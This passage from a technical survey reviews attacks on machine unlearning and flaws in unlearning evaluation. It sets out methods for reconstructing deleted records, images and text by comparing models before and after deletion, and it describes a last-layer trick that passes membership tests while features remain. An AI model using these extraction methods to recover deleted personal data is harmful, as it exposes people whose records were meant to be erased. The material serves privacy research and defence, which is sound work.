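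They demonstrated reconstruction on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar stored image. The stored images were handwritten symbols, labelled by language. The attacker queried the classifier from before and after deletion with other symbols and kept those whose label had changed, since these must have been closest to the deleted image. Taking the majority value of each pixel over the kept symbols rebuilt 40 of 100 deleted images. When the researchers fed these 40 back into the classifier, 35 received the correct label, compared with one for a similar attack on the original model alone.

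Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extended the subtraction of averages to linear regression. Let β⁺ be the weights before the deletion, β⁻ the weights after full retraining, and x the deleted person's features. Then

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

where α is an unknown number and C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together in the training data. The attacker estimates C from public data of the same kind. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, which reveals α. If the left side comes out as (6, 14, 2) and the last feature is the constant, α must be 2 and the deleted features are (3, 7, 1).

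On census income data from three US states, this attack reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, even though the models explained only about 30% of the variation in income. A likelihood-ratio membership test on a single model did little better than guessing. The attack was less accurate on logistic regression and other classifiers, where the formula is only approximate, but it usually still beat guesses based on public data.

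*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that such experiments judge success by comparing the result with the true record, which a real attacker doesn't have. The objection is weak for linear regression, where the formula gives one answer and the attacker can estimate its error from public data. It is stronger for images and text, where an attack may produce several plausible results. For Adler's code, its strength is between these two cases, because anyone who can try to log in can check a guess.

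### Recovering images from a change in weights

Neural networks have no such exact formula, but each training step moves the weights along a gradient that depends on the examples in that step. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, treat the difference between the original and unlearned weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient. Their *unlearning inversion* attack starts from a dummy image and adjusts it until its gradient points in the same direction as this estimate, while penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

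They trained image classifiers on 80% of the data, fine-tuned them on the rest and then deleted one image. After approximate unlearning, the recovered images were recognisable. After exact retraining they generally were not, because random variation between training runs hid the effect of one image, though some were recognisable when the fine-tuning set had only eight images. The approximate method was particularly easy to attack because it was a single gradient step, so the change in the weights was almost exactly what the attacker needed. When the method deleted 128 images at once, only some of the recovered images were recognisable.

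An attacker with only query access could still infer which class the deleted images came from. Hu and colleagues prepared ten inputs per class that the original model classified with near certainty, then looked for the class where the model's confidence fell most after the deletion. They ran one trial for each of ten classes, so random guessing would be right once on average.

| Share of the class deleted | Correct after approximate unlearning | Correct after exact retraining |
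|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compared this inversion attack with a basic attack that did not use the unlearned model. On chest X-rays, the similarity between reconstructed and deleted images rose from 0.50 with the basic attack to 0.90 with the inversion attack, where 1 is a perfect match.

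Most approximate methods also train on the retain set, which mixes other gradients into the change in weights. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) filter these out by keeping only directions that are prominent in the original model's gradients and weak in the unlearned model's. They attribute the leak to deleted examples having large gradients and to unlearned weights staying close to the original ones.

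The WARP defence uses the fact that different weights can give the same predictions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it doesn't change the output. WARP changes the weights in ways that barely affect predictions on the retain set, but shrink the deleted examples' gradients and move the weights further from their original values. Across six unlearning methods, it reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 64% for attackers with query access and up to 92% for those with access to the weights.

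### Extracting text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that exact deletion can also expose text. They fine-tuned two language models on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained models and fine-tuned them without 10% of it. The attacker knew the start of each deleted passage, or the question in TOFU's case, and could see both models' token probabilities. For each next token, the attack computes

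log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

and picks the token with the highest q. With w = 1 this is simply the original model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose the original model gives 5 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.3 as the next digit of Adler's code, while the retrained model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The original would output 5. With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.4 for 5 and 0.9 for 9, so the attack correctly picks 9. It considers only tokens that the original model finds at least slightly plausible.

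The table shows the share of deleted passages whose continuation the attacker recovered in full. The medical records were synthetic, and the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth.

| Model and data | Retrained model alone | Original alone | Both | Added by the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news (MUSE) | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% | 12.3 points |
| Phi-1.5, invented authors (TOFU) | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 5.0 points |
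| Llama 2 7B, news (MUSE) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 5.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B, invented authors (TOFU) | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.0 points |
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 7.0 points |

A test of the retrained model alone would have found almost nothing. But for Llama 2 on news, most of the recovered passages could be recovered from the original model alone, so releasing that model did most of the damage. The increase may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the w that worked best on the deleted texts, which a real attacker couldn't do.

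Approximate unlearning leaked less to this attack than exact retraining did. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, an attacker with both models recovered 7.3% to 9.0% of the answers after approximate unlearning, compared with 12.0% after exact retraining. Wu and colleagues attribute this to damage from unlearning. When a method makes the whole model worse, the difference between the two models no longer clearly identifies the deleted text.

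An attacker with both sets of weights can do far better against approximate methods. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text without knowing how it begins. A language model stores a vector for each token, and the attack first lists the tokens whose vectors changed during unlearning. It then assembles these tokens into sentences step by step, keeping those that are fluent under the original model and much less likely under the unlearned one. With Llama 2 7B and TOFU, the attack fully recovered 90% to 96% of the deleted texts after unlearning with six methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. With Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered 65% to 71%.

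These rates measure how many of the deleted texts appear among the attacker's results, not how many of those results are genuine. The researchers also based the search size on the true number of texts deleted in each batch. The list of changed tokens is probably much less useful after full retraining, which changes the vectors of most tokens in the data.

### When an attacker has both models

The threat is real for open-weight models, because anyone may have downloaded the original before the deletion and nobody can recall those copies. If Adler's number is easy to extract from the old weights, no change to the new ones can protect it. If it is hard to extract from the old weights alone, publishing a corrected version may let attackers recover it by comparing the two.

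If a service offers several versions of a model at once, an attacker can measure the same difference by querying them. Taking the original model offline prevents new queries to it, but an attacker may already have asked it about Adler and saved the probabilities. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic but acknowledge that some attackers may not have saved enough outputs.

Insiders and hosting companies may have both sets of weights, even if neither was released publicly. *TRACE* notes that companies keep old versions for rollback, debugging and audits. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that a difference between the models large enough to prove a deletion to an auditor is also large enough to reveal which data were deleted, and proposes hiding that difference from outside queries.

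### What reduces the leak

*Batched deletion* gives one person's record limited protection by hiding it among others. If the company deletes ten people's records before publishing a new average, the two averages reveal only the ten people's total. An attacker who knows nine of the numbers can still subtract them from the total to find the tenth. For logistic regression, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten records out of 5,000 were deleted together.

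Restricting the model's output gives only limited protection. Publishing only the most probable class and its probability left the attack's AUC near 0.95. Publishing only the class name brought it close to chance, but Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities by querying many slightly changed inputs.

Noise works well for averages because the attacker's subtraction magnifies it. If the company adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each average, the attacker's estimate of Adler's number has a standard deviation of √(100² + 99²), or about 141. Results for neural networks are mixed. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, noise strong enough to remove most of the attack's gain left the model barely better than it was before fine-tuning. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been deleted reduced extraction only slightly.

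Hu and colleagues conclude that their defences for images heavily reduce the model's usefulness, but in their own results, fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 extra images raised accuracy by 17% and blurred the reconstructions to the level they considered safe. They did not test an attacker who adapts to this defence.

Differentially private training is the only one of these measures with a general proof. It limits what the original model reveals about Adler even to someone who knows everybody else's data, and a model retrained with fresh randomness can add information only about everybody else. For one deleted record, therefore,

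success with both models ≤ e^ε · success with two models trained without the record + δ

The bound doesn't cover approximate methods that reuse the deleted record, unless the update that does so is also private. Gao and colleagues also show that strong enough differential privacy prevents every attack covered by their definitions.

Chen and colleagues' attack on privately trained logistic regression had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 at both ε = 4.64 and ε = 0.7. At ε = 4.64, the proof allows an advantage of up to 0.98, so the result shows only that this attack failed. At ε = 0.7, no attack on a single deletion can have an advantage above about 0.34.

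## Experiments that check the metrics themselves

A deletion test can miss a fact that is still in the model or falsely detect one that has been removed. Researchers have found both errors, mostly by running the tests on models whose contents they already knew.

### Attacks that bring in the answers

A recovery attack should reveal only information that the weights still hold. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attack can also add information, in which case the tester blames the unlearning method for facts that came from the attack.

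In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, so it can't have learned anything about TOFU's invented authors. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. They write that the training and held-out questions concern different people, which is true only if the split kept each author's ten questions together. If it did, the questions themselves must have contained clues to the answers, because one invented person's birthplace reveals nothing about another's. Perhaps the correct option tends to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. Some of the gain may also come from practice in answering with a letter. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered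 knowledge.

Prompts can add information too. One attack, Enhanced GCG, searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before any question. In earlier work by other researchers, it reached almost 55% accuracy on the roughly 1,300 biology questions in WMDP. Feng and colleagues compare how much such a string can hold with how much the correct answers amount to:

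capacity of the prompt = 100 · log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers recovered = 1,300 · 0.55 · log₂ 4 = 1,430 bits

The prompt could therefore hold every answer that the attack seemed to recover. The comparison understates the problem, because guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. In theory, about 380 bits are enough to raise the average accuracy to 55%.

But a prompt that could hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The attackers built theirs from fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Anything it contained about the other questions must have come from the two models used in the search. Information from the unlearned model would be a genuine recovery. However, the search also favours prompts that bring the unlearned model's internal vectors closer to the original model's, so information could have come from the original model too. This is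 a flaw in the test, because the original model knows many of the answers.

Feng and colleagues also deliberately tried to inject answers through a prompt. They fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology questions, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on it. Adding this prompt before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model, without the fine-tuning or any unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers over from the fine-tuned model, or it may just have made the ordinary model better at multiple choice. Optimising a prompt in the same way on a model that had never seen the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

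They recommend that every study state an "injection budget", a limit on the information that an attack may add. A successful attack with a smaller budget is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. They cite a model that originally scored 64.4% on the biology questions, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to over a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

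### What independent facts can rule out

Using independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, prevents the attack from re-teaching the facts being tested, but the attack can still raise scores in other ways. The fictitious authors in TOFU are largely unrelated to one another, yet Phi-1.5 still improved on questions about them. The questions, including their wrong options, must therefore be independent too. If the options are Adler's code and three random codes, no pattern can help the model guess, and any reliable gain over chance must come from the weights. Exam questions written by people or by a language model are more likely to contain helpful patterns. Those patterns would have to be very strong to explain the recovery rates of 88% and above that Deeb and Roger measured, but measuring their effect directly requires a model that never learned the facts.

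### The form of the question

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, or which answer text it gives the highest probability per token. This choice can change the result. With an Enhanced GCG prompt, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when Feng and colleagues scored the letters, but only 26.3% when they scored its free-text answers. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored the original accuracy when the researchers compared letters, but not when they compared answer texts.

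Feng and colleagues suspect that the letter score overstates how much the model retains. The free-text score may also understate it, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Which score matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs the model to write them, whereas someone who can rank all 10,000 possible codes only needs it to recognise Adler's.

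The answer format can even reverse the conclusion about a method. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that made a model answer correctly. NPO made correct answers easier to elicit than in the original model when the model had to write them out, but slightly harder when it only had to rank the correct letter above the other three.

The program that marks the answers can also hide what a model has memorised. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested models that handle images and text with a lenient scorer, which accepted any reply that contained the correct letter anywhere. When the prompt didn't list the options, this scorer gave a model without extra training 87% for the correct letters, and still gave it 84% when the researchers set the scorer to look for a wrong letter. With proper scoring, the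 original models beat the retrained ones by 18 percentage points on the forget set. With the lenient scorer, the gap was 4 points on one benchmark and −1 on another, so a tester would have concluded that the models had never memorised the forget set.

Scoring by word overlap similarly understated the difference between models on questions about people's identity. A model trained on the biographies named the right person 62% of the time, and a reference model not trained on them never did. Their word-overlap scores were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.28, because all biographies share a lot of wording.

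Other errors come from testing with exactly the material used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues found that a model can do worse on the deleted images it saw during unlearning than on new images of the same things, because it has partly learned to fail on those particular pictures. When Khan and colleagues reordered the answer options, their unlearned models got 25% of the apparently forgotten science questions right, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

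### Passing a test by changing the last layer

An image classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and its last layer turns those features into a class. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) made a model stop recognising one class by retuning only the last layer on a small part of the retain set, which left the features unchanged. The table gives the accuracy on the deleted class and, after the slash, the share of that class's images that a membership test still classified as training data.

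| Dataset | Original model | Retrained model | Last layer retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% / 0.91 | 0% / 0.37 | 0% / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% / 0.91 | 0% / 0.18 | 0% / 0.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.2% / 0.89 | 0% / 0.14 | 0% / 0.18 |

Seo and colleagues note that the trick scores better than retraining on the membership test, but this is true only if a lower score is always better. On CIFAR-10, the trick scores 0.00 and retraining scores 0.37, which makes the model easy to distinguish from a retrained one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two scores are close enough that the trick also passes a comparison with retraining.

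Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, designed a version that imitates retraining more closely. They trained the last layer to copy the original model's outputs with the deleted class removed, which took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. The resulting model came closer to the retrained model's membership score than any of five published unlearning methods did. It also came closer to the retrained model than four of the five on a measure of how much the outputs differ.

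One experiment tested what remained in the features by giving each model a new last layer and training it on 2% of the data, including examples of the deleted class. The model retrained without that class reached at most 41% accuracy on it, while models unlearned with three published methods, including SalUn, exceeded 82%. Feng and colleagues would object that the labelled examples added information, and they did, but the retrained model received the same examples and gained much less from them.

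Jeon and colleagues also propose a score for this leftover information. For each layer, they estimate the mutual information I(Z; Y) between the features Z and a label Y that records whether an image belongs to the forget set. They add up the layers and compare the unlearned model (u) with the retrained (r) and original (o) ones:

IDI = Σ [I(Zᵤ; Y) − I(Zᵣ; Y)] / Σ [I(Zₒ; Y) − I(Zᵣ; Y)]

An IDI of 0 matches a retrained model, 1 matches the original model, and a negative value means that the features separate the deleted class less well than a retrained model's do. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.94 and SCRUB −0.06. On the larger ImageNet dataset, CF-5 had nearly the same membership score as retraining (10.2% against 9.4%) but an IDI of 0.70. These experiments delete whole classes, and features that separate trucks from cars are much broader than a single record, so the results are only indirect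 evidence about whether a deletion method would leave Adler's email in the weights.

Even when a method does not game the metrics, lower scores are not always better. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with retrained ones. The retrained models still answered about 80% of the forget-set questions correctly, because most of the questions need only general knowledge. Among unlearned models with at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, those with lower forget-set accuracy tended to be closer to the retrained models. Among the 64 models below 70%, those with lower forget-set accuracy were further away, with rank correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Membership scores had little correlation with closeness to retraining (−0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero). In one setting, the attacker's advantage was 0.19 on the retrained model and 0.01 on the original, so selecting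 the lower score would have favored the original model, which had forgotten nothing.

### Testing metrics on models with known contents

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics directly. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about a tenth of the authors in TOFU, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar texts without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the facts than to a randomly chosen model without them, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

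To test the second property, *robustness*, Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 models that had been through unlearning. For each metric, they kept only the models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and whose scores on that metric indicated that the facts were gone. They then stress-tested that result in two ways.

- **Relearning.** They fine-tuned the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much as the retrained model's, the metric gets 0.5. If it rises no faster, the metric gets 1.
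- **Quantization.** They rounded the weights to four bits, which adds no information. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the metric gets 0.5. If the score doesn't rise, the metric gets 1.

The overall rating is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and a combined robustness score, which is itself the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. *Open-MMUnlearning* repeated the procedure with a model that handles images and text, and obtained a different ranking.

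| Metric | Text: faithfulness / robustness / overall | Images and text: faithfulness / robustness / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.79 / 0.85 | not tested |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 0.90 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 / 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 / 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | not tested | 0.91 / 0.99 / 0.95 |
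| KS test against a retrained model | not tested | 0.99 / 0.80 / 0.89 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 / 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Membership test Min-K%++ | 0.81 / 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.43 / 0.49 |

Extraction strength, the best overall metric on text, measures how little of the answer a model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, was the most faithful metric on text, but it often passed models that relearned the facts quickly. In the image-and-text study, the most faithful metric was the KS test, which checks whether the unlearned model's truth ratios have the same distribution as a retrained model's.

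The large differences between the two studies' ratings suggest that a metric's rating on one kind of model doesn't carry over to another. ROUGE, for example, ranked eighth of 12 on text and second of 13 on images and text. Despite its good result in the second study, a wrong answer can still get a high ROUGE score if it shares most of its words with the right one.

The overall rating can be too high for a metric that ignores the deleted facts. Such a metric has a faithfulness of 0.5, not 0, and its robustness could be almost perfect because nothing changes its score. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and 1 is 0.67, which is higher than the ratings of two of the 12 metrics in the text study. A metric's overall rating is therefore informative only if its faithfulness is well above 0.5.

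A high faithfulness score is also limited evidence, because the models with the facts had learned them in the ordinary way and nobody had trained them to hide anything. Only the robustness tests examine whether a metric can find knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, and they do so indirectly, because nobody knows for certain what an unlearned model still contains.

A simpler check is to apply a score to the original and retrained models. *Open-MMUnlearning* combines many metrics into a measure of forgetting, on which the original model scored 0.687 and the retrained one 0.696. The measure therefore hardly separates a model that knows the deleted facts from one that never learned them. GradDiff, an unlearning method, scored higher than both, at 0.781. Three methods also beat retraining on the study's overall score, which includes utility and robustness. If retraining is the standard, no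 method can be better than it, so part of the overall score must measure something other than resemblance to retraining.

The combined score of Dorna and colleagues passes this check. The retrained model scored 0.58, higher than any unlearning method, and the original model scored 0. One reason is that the privacy component penalises models that differ from a retrained one. GradDiff did best on the memorisation component, scoring 0.97 against 0.31 for the retrained model, but it scored almost zero on privacy.

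### Whether the earlier knowledge returns

A model can stop giving a deleted answer without going back to the answer it would have given before. Suppose a model knew which department Adler works in, and then trained on an email that named the wrong one. After the company deletes the email, the model should give the right department again. A test that only checks whether the model has stopped naming the wrong department would also pass a model that now names a third department.

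*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights got 65.8% of them right. The researchers trained it further on 3,000 generated passages that mixed false statements about these people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, with true statements about other subjects. In one version, accuracy fell to 45.7%. They then had the model unlearn the passages without showing it any correct facts about the people. NPO brought accuracy back to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 35.3%.

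The difference is clearest for the facts that the model had known before the false passages and got wrong after them.

| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | Wrong answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent had mostly moved probability from the planted wrong answer to other plausible answers. A metric that counts only whether the wrong answer disappears would still give it 88%, close to NPO's 94%.

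Recovery also depended on how well the model had learned the subject. Citizenship was usually recoverable, but causes of death and awards often were not. In a harsher version, the researchers replaced the names in unrelated passages with five of the people's names. Accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of three methods raised it above 33%.

NPO's success also shows that training on false statements had made the model give wrong answers without removing the correct ones from its weights. A company that trains its model to give a false code for Adler may likewise leave the real code in the weights, where it could be recovered. The experiment probably made the correct answers easier to restore than usual, though, because the false training and the unlearning both changed only the same small set of added weights. The original weights, which held the correct facts, were unchanged.

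### The same attack on a retrained model

The Phi-1.5 experiment suggests how to correct a recovery test for anything the attack adds. The tester runs the same attack, with the same data and budget, on a retrained model. Any answers recovered from that model must come from guessing, the retain set or the attack itself. Subtracting its recovery rate from the unlearned model's gives the excess recovery. The correction can be large, as it was for the retrained model that gave 62% of the "deleted" TOFU answers within 128 attempts.

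Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, published in September, show that the control is necessary even when the attacker has no data at all. Their attack tries to make an image classifier recognise a deleted class again:

1. Generate random feature vectors and pass them through the classifier's last layer.
2. Keep the vectors that the layer assigns to a retained class with high confidence, and label them with that class.
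3. Take the vectors about which the layer is least certain, and label them as the deleted class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these labelled vectors.

The attack uses no images, but it raised retrained models' accuracy on the deleted class from 0% to an average of 32.7% on CIFAR-10. Features learned from the other classes are good enough to pick out a class the model was never trained on. The table shows average accuracy on the deleted class after the attack, with the excess over the retrained models in brackets.

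| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 32.0% (−0.7) | 33.5% (−13.2) | 37.8% (−1.6) |
| SCRUB | 33.2% (+0.5) | 75.0% (+28.3) | 35.8% (−3.6) |
| SalUn | 80.9% (+48.2) | 35.7% (−11.0) | 22.8% (−16.6) |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% (+63.5) | 97.1% (+50.4) | 44.2% (+4.8) |

When compared with the first row, the results of this attack give no evidence that fine-tuning left any knowledge behind. A tester without that row would conclude that about a third of the knowledge remained on every dataset. For Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, the excess on the first two datasets is far too large for the first row to account for.

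Dehghani and colleagues mainly report a different figure, the *relearning score*, which combines the gain on the deleted class with how well the model keeps its accuracy on the others. For each of the ten deleted classes, they subtract the retrained model's score for the same class, then report the highest difference. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, that is +0.18, although the average excess is slightly negative. The maximum helps identify the most exposed class, but the highest of ten noisy differences will often be positive by chance.

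Excess recovery also applies only to the attack that produced it, because comparison with a retrained model corrects for recovery the attack itself causes but not for information it fails to recover. Dehghani and colleagues ran an older attack that uses five real images of the deleted class. On TinyImageNet, it raised the retrained model to only 4.2% but the fine-tuned model to 47.6%, an excess of 43 points, while their own attack had found no excess.

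Suppose a bank deletes the home cities of 100 customers, and an attack recovers 60 of them from the unlearned model. The same attack gets 45 right on a retrained model, because many customers live near the bank's branches. The difference of 15 percentage points is the evidence of leakage. Because the sample is only 100 facts, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from about 1 to 29 points if the two results are treated as independent.

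The excess is not the share of facts that the model kept, however. Some of the cities still in the weights are ones that the attack would have guessed anyway. If the unlearned model kept a share s of the cities and the attack guesses the others as well as it does on the retrained model, then

0.60 = s + (1 − s) · 0.45

which gives s = 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. For random codes like Adler's, the retrained model's success is close to zero and the two figures are nearly the same.

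If retraining is impossible, a tester can sometimes substitute a model released before the deleted texts existed, as Phi-1.5 was before TOFU. That model will differ from the unlearned model in other ways, so the correction is only approximate.

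## The cost in utility and computing

A company could reduce recovery success to the level of guessing by replacing all the model's weights with random numbers, or delete the fact perfectly by fully retraining the model without it. Approximate unlearning is only useful if it keeps the model working and takes less computing than full retraining. Evaluating it therefore requires measuring how much an adversary can still recover or detect, how well the model still works, and how much computing the deletion needs.

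### Weighing leaks against damage

Patil and colleagues combine the first two quantities in one objective. If M is the original model and M* the model after deletion, the developer should look for the M* that minimises

AttackSuccess@B(M*) + λ · Damage(M*, M)

Damage is the accuracy the model loses on facts it was supposed to keep. It is measured on random facts and on *neighbouring* facts, which have the same relation and the same answer as the deleted one. If the deleted fact is that a certain town is in Spain, a neighbouring fact is that another town is in Spain. A model that has learned to avoid the word "Spain" would do badly on the neighbouring facts but might look undamaged on random ones.

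λ is how much attack success the developer would accept to avoid a given amount of damage. Suppose method A leaves an attack success of 30% and lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, while method B leaves 5% and lowers accuracy by 6 points. A scores 0.30 + 0.01λ and B scores 0.05 + 0.06λ, so they tie at λ = 5, where one lost point of accuracy is as bad as five points of attack success. For customers' bank codes, λ should be well below 5, which makes B the better choice. For film release dates, λ could be well above 5, which would make A better.

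Experiments cannot determine λ, because it depends on how much a successful attack would harm people and how much users would lose from a worse model. Patil and colleagues say that estimating it requires a cost-benefit analysis for each domain, and they report attack success and damage separately. The formula also omits computing, which evaluators usually treat as a fixed limit. For example, the NeurIPS competition allowed unlearning methods about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

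### Trade-off curves

Most unlearning methods have a strength setting, such as the number of steps, and each setting gives a different combination of forgetting and utility. Plotting these combinations gives a *trade-off curve*. One method is clearly better than another only if it forgets more at the same utility, or keeps more utility at the same level of forgetting. Comparing methods at one arbitrary setting each may only show that one was run at a higher strength. For example, Patil and colleagues' defence against rephrased questions failed at ordinary strength and worked only when the edit was aggressive enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

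McKinney and colleagues build the trade-off into the method by maximising the loss on the forget set minus γ times the change in the model's outputs on the retain set, so γ plays a role similar to λ. For a small change d in the weights, the change in outputs is approximately ½ dᵀGd, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the outputs on the retain set are to each weight and combination of weights. The best direction for d is then G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the forget-set loss.

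Suppose two weights affect the forget set equally, but the first disturbs retained outputs 100 times as much as the second. Moving both by 1 gains 2 units of forgetting and causes ½(100 + 1) = 50.5 units of damage. Moving along G⁻¹g instead shifts the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second, and gains the same 2 units of forgetting with about 2 units of damage. G is hard to estimate for billions of weights. K-FADE approximates it, which is why McKinney and colleagues can report better trade-off curves than earlier methods but offer no guarantee.

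### Less leakage with and without a loss of utility

On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues also sampled answers about the authors the models were supposed to remember, and recorded the average share that were correct. The original model scored 0.369 and the retrained one 0.382. RULE, which leaked the least, scored 0.397, and BLUR-NPO scored 0.350. PMC, which trains the model on its own preferred replies to the forget-set questions, leaked 15% of the facts within 128 answers but scored only 0.235, more than a third below the original model.

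RULE therefore beats PMC on both measures, and low leakage doesn't have to reduce utility on this benchmark. RULE also scores higher than the original model, but this is probably due to extra training rather than forgetting. Unlike PMC, RULE adds the model's own good answers about retained authors to the retain set and trains on them. A fair comparison would give the original model the same extra training.

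The news articles in MUSE gave a different result.

| Method | Leakage within 128 answers | Retained score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| GradDiff | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Here RULE again leaked the least but lost more than a third of the retained score. GradDiff is a poor choice whatever the value of λ, because BLUR-NPO leaks less and retains more. The choice among NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE depends on λ.

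A recovery score can also look perfect because the model has stopped functioning on the topic. On the biology questions in WMDP, the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled. They added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When it had to write an answer, it produced gibberish, so the judge found no leak. Such a model is useless to an attacker, but if the gibberish extends to the rest of biology, it also can't help a student with a harmless question.

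### Damage to related knowledge

Ataee and Triantafillou tested how far the damage spreads in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The forget set covered hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They used ordinary exam questions on virology, college biology and computer security to test related knowledge that the model should keep. The table gives the accuracy lost, as a percentage of the original accuracy, and the factor by which perplexity rose on text from the same fields and on general text.

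| Method | Loss on forgotten questions | Loss on related questions | Perplexity, related text | Perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | ×10² | ×1.0 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | ×10⁵ | ×1.0 |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | ×10³⁰ | ×1.1 |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 22.9% | ×10²⁹ | ×1.1 |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | ×10²⁸ | ×1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | ×10⁷⁰ | ×10³ |
| LoKU+FILA | 58.9% | 59.0% | ×10⁴ | ×10³ |

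Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, DPO trains the model to prefer other answers, and LoKU+FILA trains a small set of added weights. Every method that produced substantial forgetting also damaged related knowledge. The percentages understate the loss because they don't correct for guessing. Three of the ruined models lost exactly 59.0% on the related questions, probably because they were reduced to guessing. If so, RMU destroyed nearly half of the related knowledge along with almost 90% of the hazardous knowledge.

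RMU and Adaptive-RMU also show why methods should be compared at equal levels of forgetting. Adaptive-RMU removed 5.5 points more of the hazardous knowledge than RMU, but also 21 points more of the related knowledge. With only one result for each method, we can't tell whether Adaptive-RMU is a worse method or was just run at a stronger setting.

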